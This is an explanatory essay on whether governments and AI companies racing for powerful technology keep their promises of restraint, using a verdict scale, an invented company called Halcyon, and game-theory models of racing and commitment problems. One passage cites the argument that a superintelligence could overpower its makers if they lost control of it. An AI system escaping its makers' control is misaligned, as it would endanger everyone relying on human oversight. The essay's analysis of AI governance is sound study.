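# Whether actors keep commitments to restraint made while racing to gain control of powerful technology

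## What is promised and what counts as keeping it

Governments, armies, scientists and companies that compete for a powerful technology often promise restraint, whether by being careful while pursuing it or by using it well once they have it. In the newest example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for slower development of the most capable AI models. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported the day's events and noted that the four still had to agree on what "slow" means and then follow through. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, everyone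 would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture (rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit) or an election-season stunt.

A commitment is a stated undertaking about one's own future conduct, whether or not anything enforces it, so a treaty and a social media post can both be commitments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rival states about advanced AI, calls a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the promiser will uphold it. Usually they believe it because keeping the promise will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Whether a commitment is credible is a separate question from whether it is kept, since people sometimes keep promises that nobody trusted.

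Restraint means not using an advantage, or not taking a risky step, when one could. So a company that stops work because it has run out of computer chips has not shown restraint. Patell and Guest use the word more narrowly, to mean a state's choice not to threaten its rivals' survival when it could easily destroy them with AI.

A race is a contest in which arriving first brings a large advantage and taking care slows competitors down. If care didn't slow them down, nobody would need to promise it. The largest prize in a race is a decisive advantage, a lead so great that rivals can no longer stop the leader from getting its way, though most races have had smaller prizes. Patell and Guest add that the leader must be able to keep this advantage indefinitely. They doubt that AI could provide one, partly because the leader would first have to limit the damage from its rivals' retaliation to what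 it could bear.

### Three promises that people confuse

Racers promise to be careful during the race, to slow down near its end, and to use power well (or hand it back) after winning. OpenAI made all three promises in its 2018 charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company promises to do the research that would make AGI safe, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all.

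A promise to take care has to be kept every working day. Scientists make it to their colleagues and the public, and companies make it to customers, staff and governments. In 2023 and 2024, for instance, sixteen companies promised the White House that they would have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, and that they would guard the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later tried to score how well the companies had kept their promises.

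Actors racing to develop a powerful technology make promises to slow down mainly to one another. States make them in arms talks, scientists when they agree to halt a line of experiments, and companies when they offer to stop if their rivals stop. Such a promise takes effect when the technology is almost within reach, so someone has to recognize when that point has come. Slowing down then is a large sacrifice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei has written that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that paused for weeks could therefore lose its place.

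A promise about power has to be kept once the race is over. States make such promises to rival states, and soldiers who have seized a government make them to citizens, usually by promising elections by a certain date. OpenAI makes its promise to humanity, to which it says it owes its primary duty, but humanity cannot enforce the promise in court. By the time a promise has to be kept, penalties that once deterred the promiser from breaking it may be too small to matter, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. New leaders or altered views may also have changed what the promiser wants, which they call type shift.

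A good record of keeping one kind of commitment is limited evidence that an actor would keep another. A company could publish every safety test on time for ten years, and outsiders still wouldn't know whether it would stop development with a rival one month behind, let alone what it would do with a monopoly.

### Six verdicts

Journalists have already built a scale for judging whether election promises are kept. On the *MAGA-Meter*, reporters at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, rate Donald Trump's 2024 campaign promises as kept, broken, compromise, stalled, in the works or not yet rated. They judge verifiable outcomes and ignore intentions and effort. They treat "stalled" and "in the works" as interim labels, and when a president's term ends they rate every promise as kept, broken or compromise, according to the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses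 the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025).

A presidency ends on a known day. A race for a technology doesn't, and racers often rewrite their promises halfway through, so a scale for racers needs room for that:

- Kept: the occasion for the promise came, and the promiser did what the wording required.
- Kept in part: the promiser did some of it, or did it for a shorter time than the wording required.
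- Openly revised: before the occasion came, the promiser announced that it was changing or withdrawing the promise.
- Broken: the occasion came and the promiser did something else. A new policy announced afterwards does not mend this.
- Lapsed without notice: the promiser dropped the promise and told nobody.
- Not yet tested: the occasion has not come.

Openly revising a commitment is more honest than breaking it, and it gives staff, rivals and governments a chance to react. But it still lets an actor avoid the sacrifice it promised by withdrawing shortly before that sacrifice is due.

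Whether a promise counts as kept depends heavily on its wording and on when it is judged, as an invented case shows. A company called Halcyon is racing two rivals to build an AI that designs medicines. In January it promises restraint if an outside laboratory finds that the model can also design nerve agents. In late May the laboratory finds that it can. Halcyon stops training for five weeks but keeps selling the current version, and its rivals never pause. In July Halcyon resumes training with a new filter, which the laboratory has not examined.

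| What Halcyon promised in January | Verdict in April | Verdict in June | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will put safety first" | None possible | None possible | None possible |
| "We will pause training if the laboratory finds the danger" | Not yet tested | Kept | Kept |
| "We will stop training and sales until the laboratory confirms a remedy" | Not yet tested | Kept in part | Broken |
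| "We will pause if both our rivals do" | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

Halcyon's conduct is the same in every row. If Halcyon had announced in April that it would now stop only if its rivals stopped too, the promise about training and sales would count as openly revised. If it had quietly deleted the promise from its website in April and carried on, the promise would count as lapsed without notice.

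The bottom row is a conditional commitment, which binds only if others act likewise or a stated event occurs. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, dismissed an Anthropic pledge of this form as one that "never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. That is a fair warning about how to score such promises, but a racer can have decent reasons for making them, since stopping alone may hand the race to somebody less careful.

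The verdict on the real statements of September 2026 has already changed. The day after Amodei's essay, they could only be rated "not yet tested". By 30 November, Lotz wrote, Amodei was reporting that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date, but the blogger accepts that the schedule changed, because the company's share prospectus also disclosed a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. The fair verdict is probably "kept in part, on the company's own dates". Where outsiders cannot see the conduct at all, no verdict is possible, and the lack of one should not be treated as evidence that the commitment was kept.

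### Why the record is hard to read

Nobody can show that a promise was broken if it is too vague to check. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, a study of 18,743 pledges from 12 countries, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) therefore counted a statement as a pledge only if a researcher could gather evidence and argue that the party had or hadn't done what it said. They treated a vow that government will show "respect for families" as rhetoric, however firmly it was worded. When nine of the researchers marked the pledges in part of one Canadian manifesto, pairs of them agreed on about 74 percent of the statements on average. When seven researchers looked at the same evidence on 40 pledges, they agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the party had fulfilled each one fully, partly or not at all. The two figures were calculated with different formulas, so they only tentatively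 suggest that people argue more about what somebody promised than about what they did, but the Halcyon case fits that pattern.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the White House commitments. They found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. The July 2023 wording also covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company whose models never passed that level could do nothing without breaking a commitment. That September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

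Altman's version of the 2026 promise is even harder to test. He wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", in a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), but nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, so a new training run would not in itself break Anthropic's promise. The same essay did contain one promise that Anthropic could be shown to have broken. The company undertook to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, including offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

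Selection is a deeper problem that better wording won't fix. Few races have had a clear winner, and hardly any winner has held a decisive advantage. Losers never get the chance to keep their promises about how they would use power, so nobody learns whether they would have kept them. Because care slows a racer down, one who keeps a promise of care is, other things being equal, a little less likely to win, so people who cut corners are probably overrepresented among the winners. The promises may be skewed too. Thomson and colleagues suspected that parties which have never governed make pledges that are harder to fulfil, since they may not expect to have to fulfil them. A racer far behind the leader can likewise make generous promises about how it would use a victory.

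Broken promises tend to get more attention than kept ones. Müller (2020), in *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled*, collected over 430,000 statements about political promises from 22 newspapers in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom between 1979 and 2017. On average the papers covered broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones, and the British tabloids *The Sun* and the *Daily Mirror* covered them 3.5 to 4 times as often. Yet in Thomson and colleagues' data, British governing parties had at least partly fulfilled 86 percent of their pledges. Naurin, Soroka and Markwat (2019), in *Asymmetric Accountability*, ran two survey experiments with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents and found that broken pledges often count for more than fulfilled ones when people judge a government.

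The imbalance should be worse for promises of restraint, because keeping one means that nothing happens, as when a weapon stays in its bunker or no one runs an experiment. Secrecy can also hide breaches as easily as good conduct. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit only for what they themselves had made public, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Some of those 11 may have had poor security, but others may have had good security and kept quiet about it, as a sensible security team might advise.

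### What each kind of evidence can contribute

No single body of evidence solves all of these problems. Theorists can work out when a winner would have reason to keep its word, but not how often real winners act on such reasons. Experimenters, unlike historians, can give people power at random, which removes the selection problem, and compare what those people promised with what they did. But their experiments have small stakes and short horizons, with a few dollars in play over an afternoon.

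Political records cover many promises made by people with real power. Governing parties in Thomson and colleagues' study at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of their pledges, and 89 percent of their pledges to leave something as it was. The higher figure almost certainly overestimates how often winners of a race for technology would keep promises of restraint, although these are also promises not to do something. A party that leaves a law alone often gives up little, while a winner who holds back gives up part of what they won. Thomson and colleagues also found that parties governing alone fulfilled more of their pledges than parties in coalitions. Control helps people keep promises to act, but it tempts those who promised restraint to break their word. Leaders who promised to give up power are therefore a closer comparison than parties that promised tax cuts.

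The history of weapons and dangerous biology comes nearest to a real race between fearful actors, but the cases are few, and each has peculiarities that a determined reader can use to dismiss it. Companies leave many dated documents, so outsiders can compare the wording from year to year and catch both revisions and silent lapses. AI developers are the actors whose future conduct is in question. Their promises of care and of slowing down have begun to be tested, but their promises about power have not, because no company yet holds the position in which it would have to keep them.

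## The case for racing now and acting responsibly later

Racers who promise restraint later usually have an argument for not showing it yet. Scientists who feared a German atomic bomb used a version of it in the Second World War, and people who work on AI have since written it out in full. In a racer's own voice, it runs like this:

1. Somebody will build this technology whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape much of what follows.
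3. We would use that lead better than our rivals would.
4. If we stop alone, we only hand them the lead.
5. So we should race, accept some added risk, and be careful once we are ahead.

Amodei still accepts much of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that set off the September slowdown talk. He wrote that not building AI "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he called building it too fast reckless. Early in 2025, he explained the last step to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making its own systems safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at greater length in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants democracies to build superintelligence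 (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) first, with enough of a lead to "cash in" part of it for safety.

Step 5 states the promise of restraint openly, but step 3 also depends on it, because "we would use the lead better" is a prediction about what the winner will do when nobody can stop it.

### Somebody will build it anyway

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the first premise. He thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because new technologies develop where they are profitable and governments can change what is profitable. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, worries that racers may create the rival they fear. In early 2025, the available evidence suggested to him that China's government wanted particular uses of AI more than a machine that could do everything. A commission that advises the US Congress had nevertheless recommended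 a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner replies that China's leaders will make an all-out effort once they see how much AI can do and how much money it can make, so planners should assume one. A racer can also make the weaker claim that its own withdrawal would make little difference, even if the technology isn't inevitable. This is believable from a company in fifth place but much less so from the leader, because whoever builds the technology first shows everyone else that it can be done and gives them something to copy or steal.

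The argument that somebody will build the technology anyway also ignores when they will build it. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially, if developers use the time to improve alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). If he is right, a racer who brings the date forward does harm, even if somebody else would eventually have built the same thing.

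### What the winner does next

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the 1991 Gulf War. He says an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers would make decades of military progress in that time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likewise compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

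But shaping the future takes more than winning a battle. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. Iraq is Aschenbrenner's own example. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the leader must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should stop mattering.

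*'Winning' AI Arms Races*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, imagines that the United States reaches AGI a year before China and demonstrates it, which prompts China to start a crash program. During that year, Washington could hack Chinese AI projects as aggressively as it dares. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes, or license the technology to China to buy it off. It could also do nothing to stop China and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. Gwern suspects that most racers have no idea which of these they want, and asks those who do have a plan why they expect a future government to follow it. Gwern also doesn't accept that the AGIs will come up with a solution, because if the winner is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work, a smarter adviser can only recommend a plan the winner will reject.

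Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer its adversaries a deal in which they accept limits on dangerous AI, and the United States shares the peaceful benefits and guarantees not to interfere in their affairs. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defend one another, and gradually admit any country prepared to meet their standards. Because both have plans, Gwern's question is a weaker objection to them than to people who talk only about winning. But both plans consist largely of promises about how the stronger side will behave. Aschenbrenner's guarantee would go to countries that could no longer punish the United States for breaking it. He expects them to accept because they will have no other option, whereas Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, says China will not agree to pace AI on terms that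 leave it permanently in second place.

The plan to be careful once ahead also requires a long lead. Aschenbrenner admits that a lead of only two months would leave "no margin at all for safety", and the democracies would almost certainly race on. Amodei's six months would be a quarter of an imagined two-year lead. For an American company only a few months ahead of its rivals, a quarter of the lead is a few weeks. A racer that sincerely promises to use its lead for safety may therefore win by too little to keep the promise.

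In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls on chips would widen the gap between the United States and China and so give more time for care, though he said this "may be futile". Holding a rival back is a more coherent plan than simply going faster, but export controls don't help a company whose closest rival is also American and buys the same chips.

### Why every racer trusts itself

Americans in the AI race warn that a Chinese victory would entrench dictatorship, and Chinese commentators warn of American dominance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's slowdown proposal as an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

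Both sides may well be sincere. Each racer judges every possible winner by its own values, so it nearly always prefers its own victory, and two racers can do this without disagreeing about any facts. A racer also knows its own plans but has to infer a rival's from past conduct, and a cautious person assumes the worst. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and then lists its camps, its surveillance and its threats to Taiwan. People who lose faith in their own side tend to leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic in September 2026 after warning that the companies were building systems they "may not be able to control", as Business Standard reports. Those who stay mostly agree with one another, and their faith in their own side won't be tested until the race is over.

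It doesn't follow that all racers are equally good. There are good grounds for preferring a victory by a country with courts and elections to one by a dictatorship. Aschenbrenner puts his trust in these institutions. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants to preserve "mechanisms of error correction". Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI able to dominate foreign powers would also let the few people in charge of it dominate their own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A country in a race would also build it quickly and in secret, so voters would have had little say. Amodei similarly writes that soon neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would find it hard to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power". The third premise has to be true of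 whoever is in charge after the win, so it may fail even if it is true of the racers today.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to this whole pattern of reasoning in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025). He judges a style of argument by how easily people can use it to defend something they had already decided on for other reasons, and warns that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". "Power now, good later" does badly on this test. A well-meaning person and a would-be dictator who both accept it will raise the same money, hire the same engineers and make the same promises to act responsibly, so nobody can tell them apart by their behavior until one of them wins.

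Buterin gives outsiders a reason to infer almost nothing about a racer's character from hearing the argument for racing. He hasn't shown that racing is wrong, since an argument may be sound even if dishonest people can use it. As a defence, he recommends firm principles that clever reasoning cannot override, and avoiding incentives that distort judgement. Such incentives would be hard for Anthropic to avoid. Karpf describes the company as currently winning the race and heading for a stock market listing, and objects to letting the front-runner set the pace even if its chief executive's concern is genuine.

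Buterin also tells would-be safety researchers not to work for companies that speed up fully autonomous frontier AI. A racer would return to the fourth premise and reply that if everyone with principles took this advice, people without them would win. Racers who want outsiders to believe them could take the less drastic step of announcing beforehand how large a lead would start the careful phase, how long that phase would last and who would do the measuring. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have at least made a start by mentioning six months.

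### Stopping alone and stopping together

Few people dispute the fourth premise. Amodei told ChinaTalk it is "absolutely correct" that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down. Trump rejected the 2026 slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Even Bauschard, who finds much of the race talk unproven, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But the premise is only about one country stopping alone. Racers often go straight from it to the conclusion, as if nobody could agree to slow down together.

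Aschenbrenner argues that an international treaty on AI safety "seems fanciful" because governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each would be tempted to cheat with a secret crash program, and would know that the others were too.

If he is right, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each player likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. They argue from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. A nuclear-armed rival facing permanent defeat might attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system able to overpower a superpower could also overpower its makers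 if they lost control of it. Because of these risks and the danger of a coup, they conclude, a state should prefer that nobody build superintelligence over racing to build it first.

Whether a state should race depends heavily on which game it is playing, as some invented payoffs illustrate. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, a race between both sides at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, the state should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. If racing alone is worth 9, it should hold back only if it thinks that chance is better than even. If racing alone is worth 11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the state should race even if it is certain that its rival won't.

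Katzke and Futerman admit that a trust dilemma can still end in a race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would decide not to build if the second risk fell below the first, and they argue that even imperfect inspections could give states enough confidence.

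*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or to race, where a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Either side of this dispute can be right in the model, depending heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. One case is a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states that are both fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Under the model's formulas, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If the states are moderately unsure about the technology, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one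 state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

Katzke and Futerman therefore seem right in a wide range of cases, but not all. Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the danger they perceive, whatever the real danger is. A president who thinks the risk is hype could race against a rival who would gladly have stopped.

The fourth premise is weaker for companies in the same country. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law could bind all the Western developers, whereas the United States and China face each other in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them. A law that slowed every American company equally would not make any of them fall behind the others, although it would reduce the country's lead over China. The Business Times noted that without a law, companies that coordinated a slowdown might run into trouble with antitrust enforcers.

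### How likely the promise has to be

Suppose Halcyon, the invented drug-design company, has only one rival and must decide whether to race. On a scale where a catastrophe scores 0 and the best outcome scores 1, a win for the rival scores 0.2. A win for Halcyon scores 1 if it keeps its promise to use the technology well and 0.1 if it doesn't. If Halcyon races, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and if there is no catastrophe, each company is equally likely to win. If Halcyon doesn't race, the risk is 10 percent, and the rival wins if there is no catastrophe.

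Call the chance that Halcyon keeps its word q. A Halcyon win is then worth 0.1 + 0.9q on average, and the two options compare as follows:

- Racing: 0.8 × [0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9q) + 0.5 × 0.2] = 0.12 + 0.36q
- Standing aside: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

Racing is better once q, the probability that Halcyon keeps its word, exceeds about 17 percent. Halcyon could therefore think it had an 80 percent chance of breaking its word and still conclude that it ought to race, even though racing doubles the risk of catastrophe.

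If the rival would agree to a negotiated slowdown worth 0.40 to Halcyon, racing would have to be worth more than 0.40 instead of 0.18, so q would have to exceed about 78 percent. The threshold rises because Halcyon has a better alternative, even though it is as trustworthy as before. If the slowdown were worth more than 0.48, Halcyon shouldn't race even if it were certain to keep its word.

Other changes to the numbers raise the bar too:

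| What Halcyon assumes | Racing is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| The original numbers, with standing aside as the alternative | 17% |
| A catastrophe is worth −1 instead of 0 | 44% |
| It has an even chance of getting the slowdown, and stands aside if talks fail | 47% |
| The rival's win is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 58% |
| It can certainly have the slowdown | 78% |

So a racer has a lot to gain from believing that its rival is terrible and that no deal is possible, because either belief lowers the standard its own promise has to meet. A company in the middle of a race is badly placed to judge either belief fairly.

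The example treats the race as a single decision, but real racers choose again every few months and watch each other. The rival may hurry and cut corners if Halcyon enters, or relax if it stays out. Roussel and colleagues list other gaps in their two-player model that also apply here. More players would probably make restraint harder, a racer might carry on with extra care instead of choosing between racing and pausing, and a loser might still build the technology.

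The example also treats q as fixed, but it probably depends on how Halcyon wins. A company that has cut corners for years and wins by two weeks may have different leaders by then, and it will have little room to be generous. Halcyon also has to estimate q itself. If it trusts itself as much as most racers do, its estimate will be close to 100 percent, and racing will look better in every row of the table.

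## Theory of why a winner might break its word

Halcyon can estimate the chance that it will keep its promise by asking what it would gain and lose by breaking it on the day it falls due, without having to judge its own sincerity. Economists and political scientists have reasoned about promises in this way for decades. They conclude that even an honest promiser with good aims can have strong reasons to break its word when that day comes. They call this a commitment problem, a situation in which a promise would benefit everyone now but the promiser will later have reason to break it.

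### Plans that stop being the best plan

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use the example of houses on a flood plain to explain the problem. A government would rather nobody built there, so it says it won't pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build somewhere else. But they can see that once there is a town, the government will want to protect it. So they build the town, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government's aims haven't changed, but refusing to pay for dams was the best plan only while it could still keep people away.

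Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. A government that has promised stable prices therefore has a reason to cause unexpected inflation after people have made their plans. People anticipate this and plan for inflation, so the country gets higher inflation and no extra jobs. The government would have done better if it had been unable to break its promise.

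None of this requires bad faith or short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott assume that the government has a fixed aim that everyone agrees on, and that it considers how each decision affects the whole future. Stokey (2003) emphasizes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem appears even in a society of identical households. Economists call this the time consistency problem, and Kydland and Prescott's work on it helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

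A racer can lose its reason to keep a promise once its rivals have acted on it. Suppose a company offers a share of its future profits to any rival that leaves the race. Once the rivals have left, the company has what it wanted, and each payment only reduces its profits. Aschenbrenner's proposed guarantee to America's adversaries has the same weakness, because the United States would gain little by honoring it after they had accepted its terms.

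Governments do keep some promises of this kind, such as patents. Once an invention exists, the best policy for that invention alone would be to let everyone copy it. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously recommend this, because they also consider the incentive to invent. A government always has future inventors to encourage, which gives it a reason to keep honoring patents, but the winner of a decisive advantage may never again need anyone to rely on its promises.

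### Why a rising power can't reassure its rivals

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that states sometimes fail to reach one partly because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to accept later the terms it would accept today.

Suppose two states are dividing something valuable, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. The rising state would have a 30 percent chance of winning everything that was left if they fought today, and a 70 percent chance in a few years. From a war today, the declining state can expect 56 percent of the original value (70 percent of the remaining 80) and the rising state 24 percent. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40 in favor of the declining state. But once the rising state has grown, it can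 expect 56 percent from a war and will no longer settle for 40. The declining state attacks now because it can expect 56 percent from a war today and would get at most 44 percent later.

These figures are invented, but they follow a model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006). If both states are very patient, the declining state attacks whenever the coming shift in the chance of victory is larger than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of what is at stake that war destroys. When war destroys 20 percent, any shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. When war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. The declining state then accepts worse terms rather than fight, so peace holds even if the rising state breaks its word.

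In Fearon's version, distrust arises from the two states' situation, even though they understand each other perfectly and neither is bent on conquest. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns feared he would use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it wouldn't push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He also gives secrecy and bluffing a large share of the blame for the First World War.

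A similar difficulty stops rulers from selling their power. Suppose a dictator takes 30 from a national income of 100, which would be 200 under a better government. The citizens could pay the dictator 50 a year to retire, and everybody would be richer. According to the political Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely should reach deals like this whoever holds power. The economist Daron Acemoglu objects that nobody can enforce them. The new government could stop paying once the dictator retired, and a dictator paid in advance could keep the money and stay in power. Courts can't help, because whoever holds power doesn't have to obey them. The experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly supports Acemoglu's view, since groups did better when their members had more ways to bind themselves.

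Acemoglu's objection applies to well-meaning winners too. A company that intends to hand over control of a powerful AI needs the recipients to promise not to use it against the company. If the company can't trust that promise, it has a respectable reason to break its own promise to hand over control.

### What victory does to a penalty

Patell and Guest's power shift problem can be explained with simple arithmetic. Suppose Halcyon has promised to sell its drug-design AI cheaply to every hospital. Keeping the promise is worth 60 to Halcyon, and breaking it is worth 100 before any penalty. While the race is still on, Halcyon would lose 50 by breaking the promise, because customers and staff would go over to its rivals. That would leave it with 50, less than the 60 it gets by keeping the promise, so it keeps its word.

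After Halcyon wins, customers and staff have nowhere else to go, and the penalty drops to 10. Breaking the promise now leaves Halcyon with 90, compared with 60 for keeping it, so it breaks its word even though its aims and the wording of the promise haven't changed. The promise holds only while the penalty exceeds 40, the difference between 100 and 60. Patell and Guest similarly derive that a public promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it.

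The original penalty would have made even a ruthless company keep the promise, so Halcyon's good behavior during the race was weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

A fixed penalty can become too small to deter a winner if the winner's payoffs grow. Patell and Guest point out that AI might make an economy grow so fast that sums which look enormous today would seem trivial. If victory multiplied its payoffs by ten, Halcyon would get 1,000 from breaking its promise and 600 from keeping it. The penalty would then have to exceed 400, so even the original 50 would be far too little.

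Some penalties are audience costs, meaning that voters, staff, customers or allies punish a promiser for breaking its word. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments would certainly object, but a country powerful enough not to need the international system might not care how they treated it.

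### Repeated dealings

Many promises that no court enforces survive because the two sides expect to deal with each other again, and whoever cheats loses future business. Halcyon's penalties could arise this way. Suppose that its partners would refuse to work with it for five years after a breach. Before victory, it would lose 10 for each year without them, or 50 in total. After victory, it can do most of their work itself, so it would lose only 2 a year, or 10 in total.

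Before Halcyon won, a boycott of more than four years would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. After it won, the boycott would have to last more than 20 years, and the partners would have to hold together all that time while their hospitals went without the world's best drug-design system. If Halcyon didn't need the partners at all, even a permanent boycott wouldn't make cheating unprofitable.

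Fearon describes an extreme case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Neither can rely on a threat to retaliate later, however long they expect to be neighbors, because a successful betrayal kills the victim. Repeated dealings protect a promise only if the injured party survives the first breach and can still punish it.

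Few winners of a technological race would be in the gunslinger's position. Overcharged hospitals, for example, can complain, lobby and fund a competitor. A contest in which one state could disarm the other overnight is much closer to the gunslinger's situation. Even a dominant state would lose something by breaking its word. Patell and Guest suggest that it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered by outgrowing its adversaries. They think this loss is real but probably too small to make a promise credible by itself.

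### When the promiser changes

In the scenario so far, Halcyon's goals have stayed the same. Patell and Guest's type shift problem arises when those goals change, because new people take over or existing leaders change their minds. Rivals may expect the change to be for the worse, since leaders may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive advantage would confer, so past conduct is not much of a guide to how anyone would use it.

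Small yearly risks of such a change add up quickly. Suppose that restrained leaders have a 90 percent chance of still being in charge, and still being restrained, a year later:

| Years after the promise | Chance that leaders have stayed restrained throughout |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 35% |

Even a rival that completely trusts today's leaders should expect slightly less than even odds that the commitment still holds after seven years. This result depends heavily on how likely the commitment is to survive each year. At 98 percent a year, it has an 87 percent chance of lasting seven years.

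The table also leaves out the possibility that restrained leaders return to power. If aggressive leaders had a 20 percent chance each year of giving way to restrained ones, the chance that restrained leaders are in charge after seven years would rise from 48 to about 69 percent. This increase is reassuring if the promise concerns something reversible, such as prices, but much less so if one aggressive leader could do permanent damage in a single year or cancel the next election.

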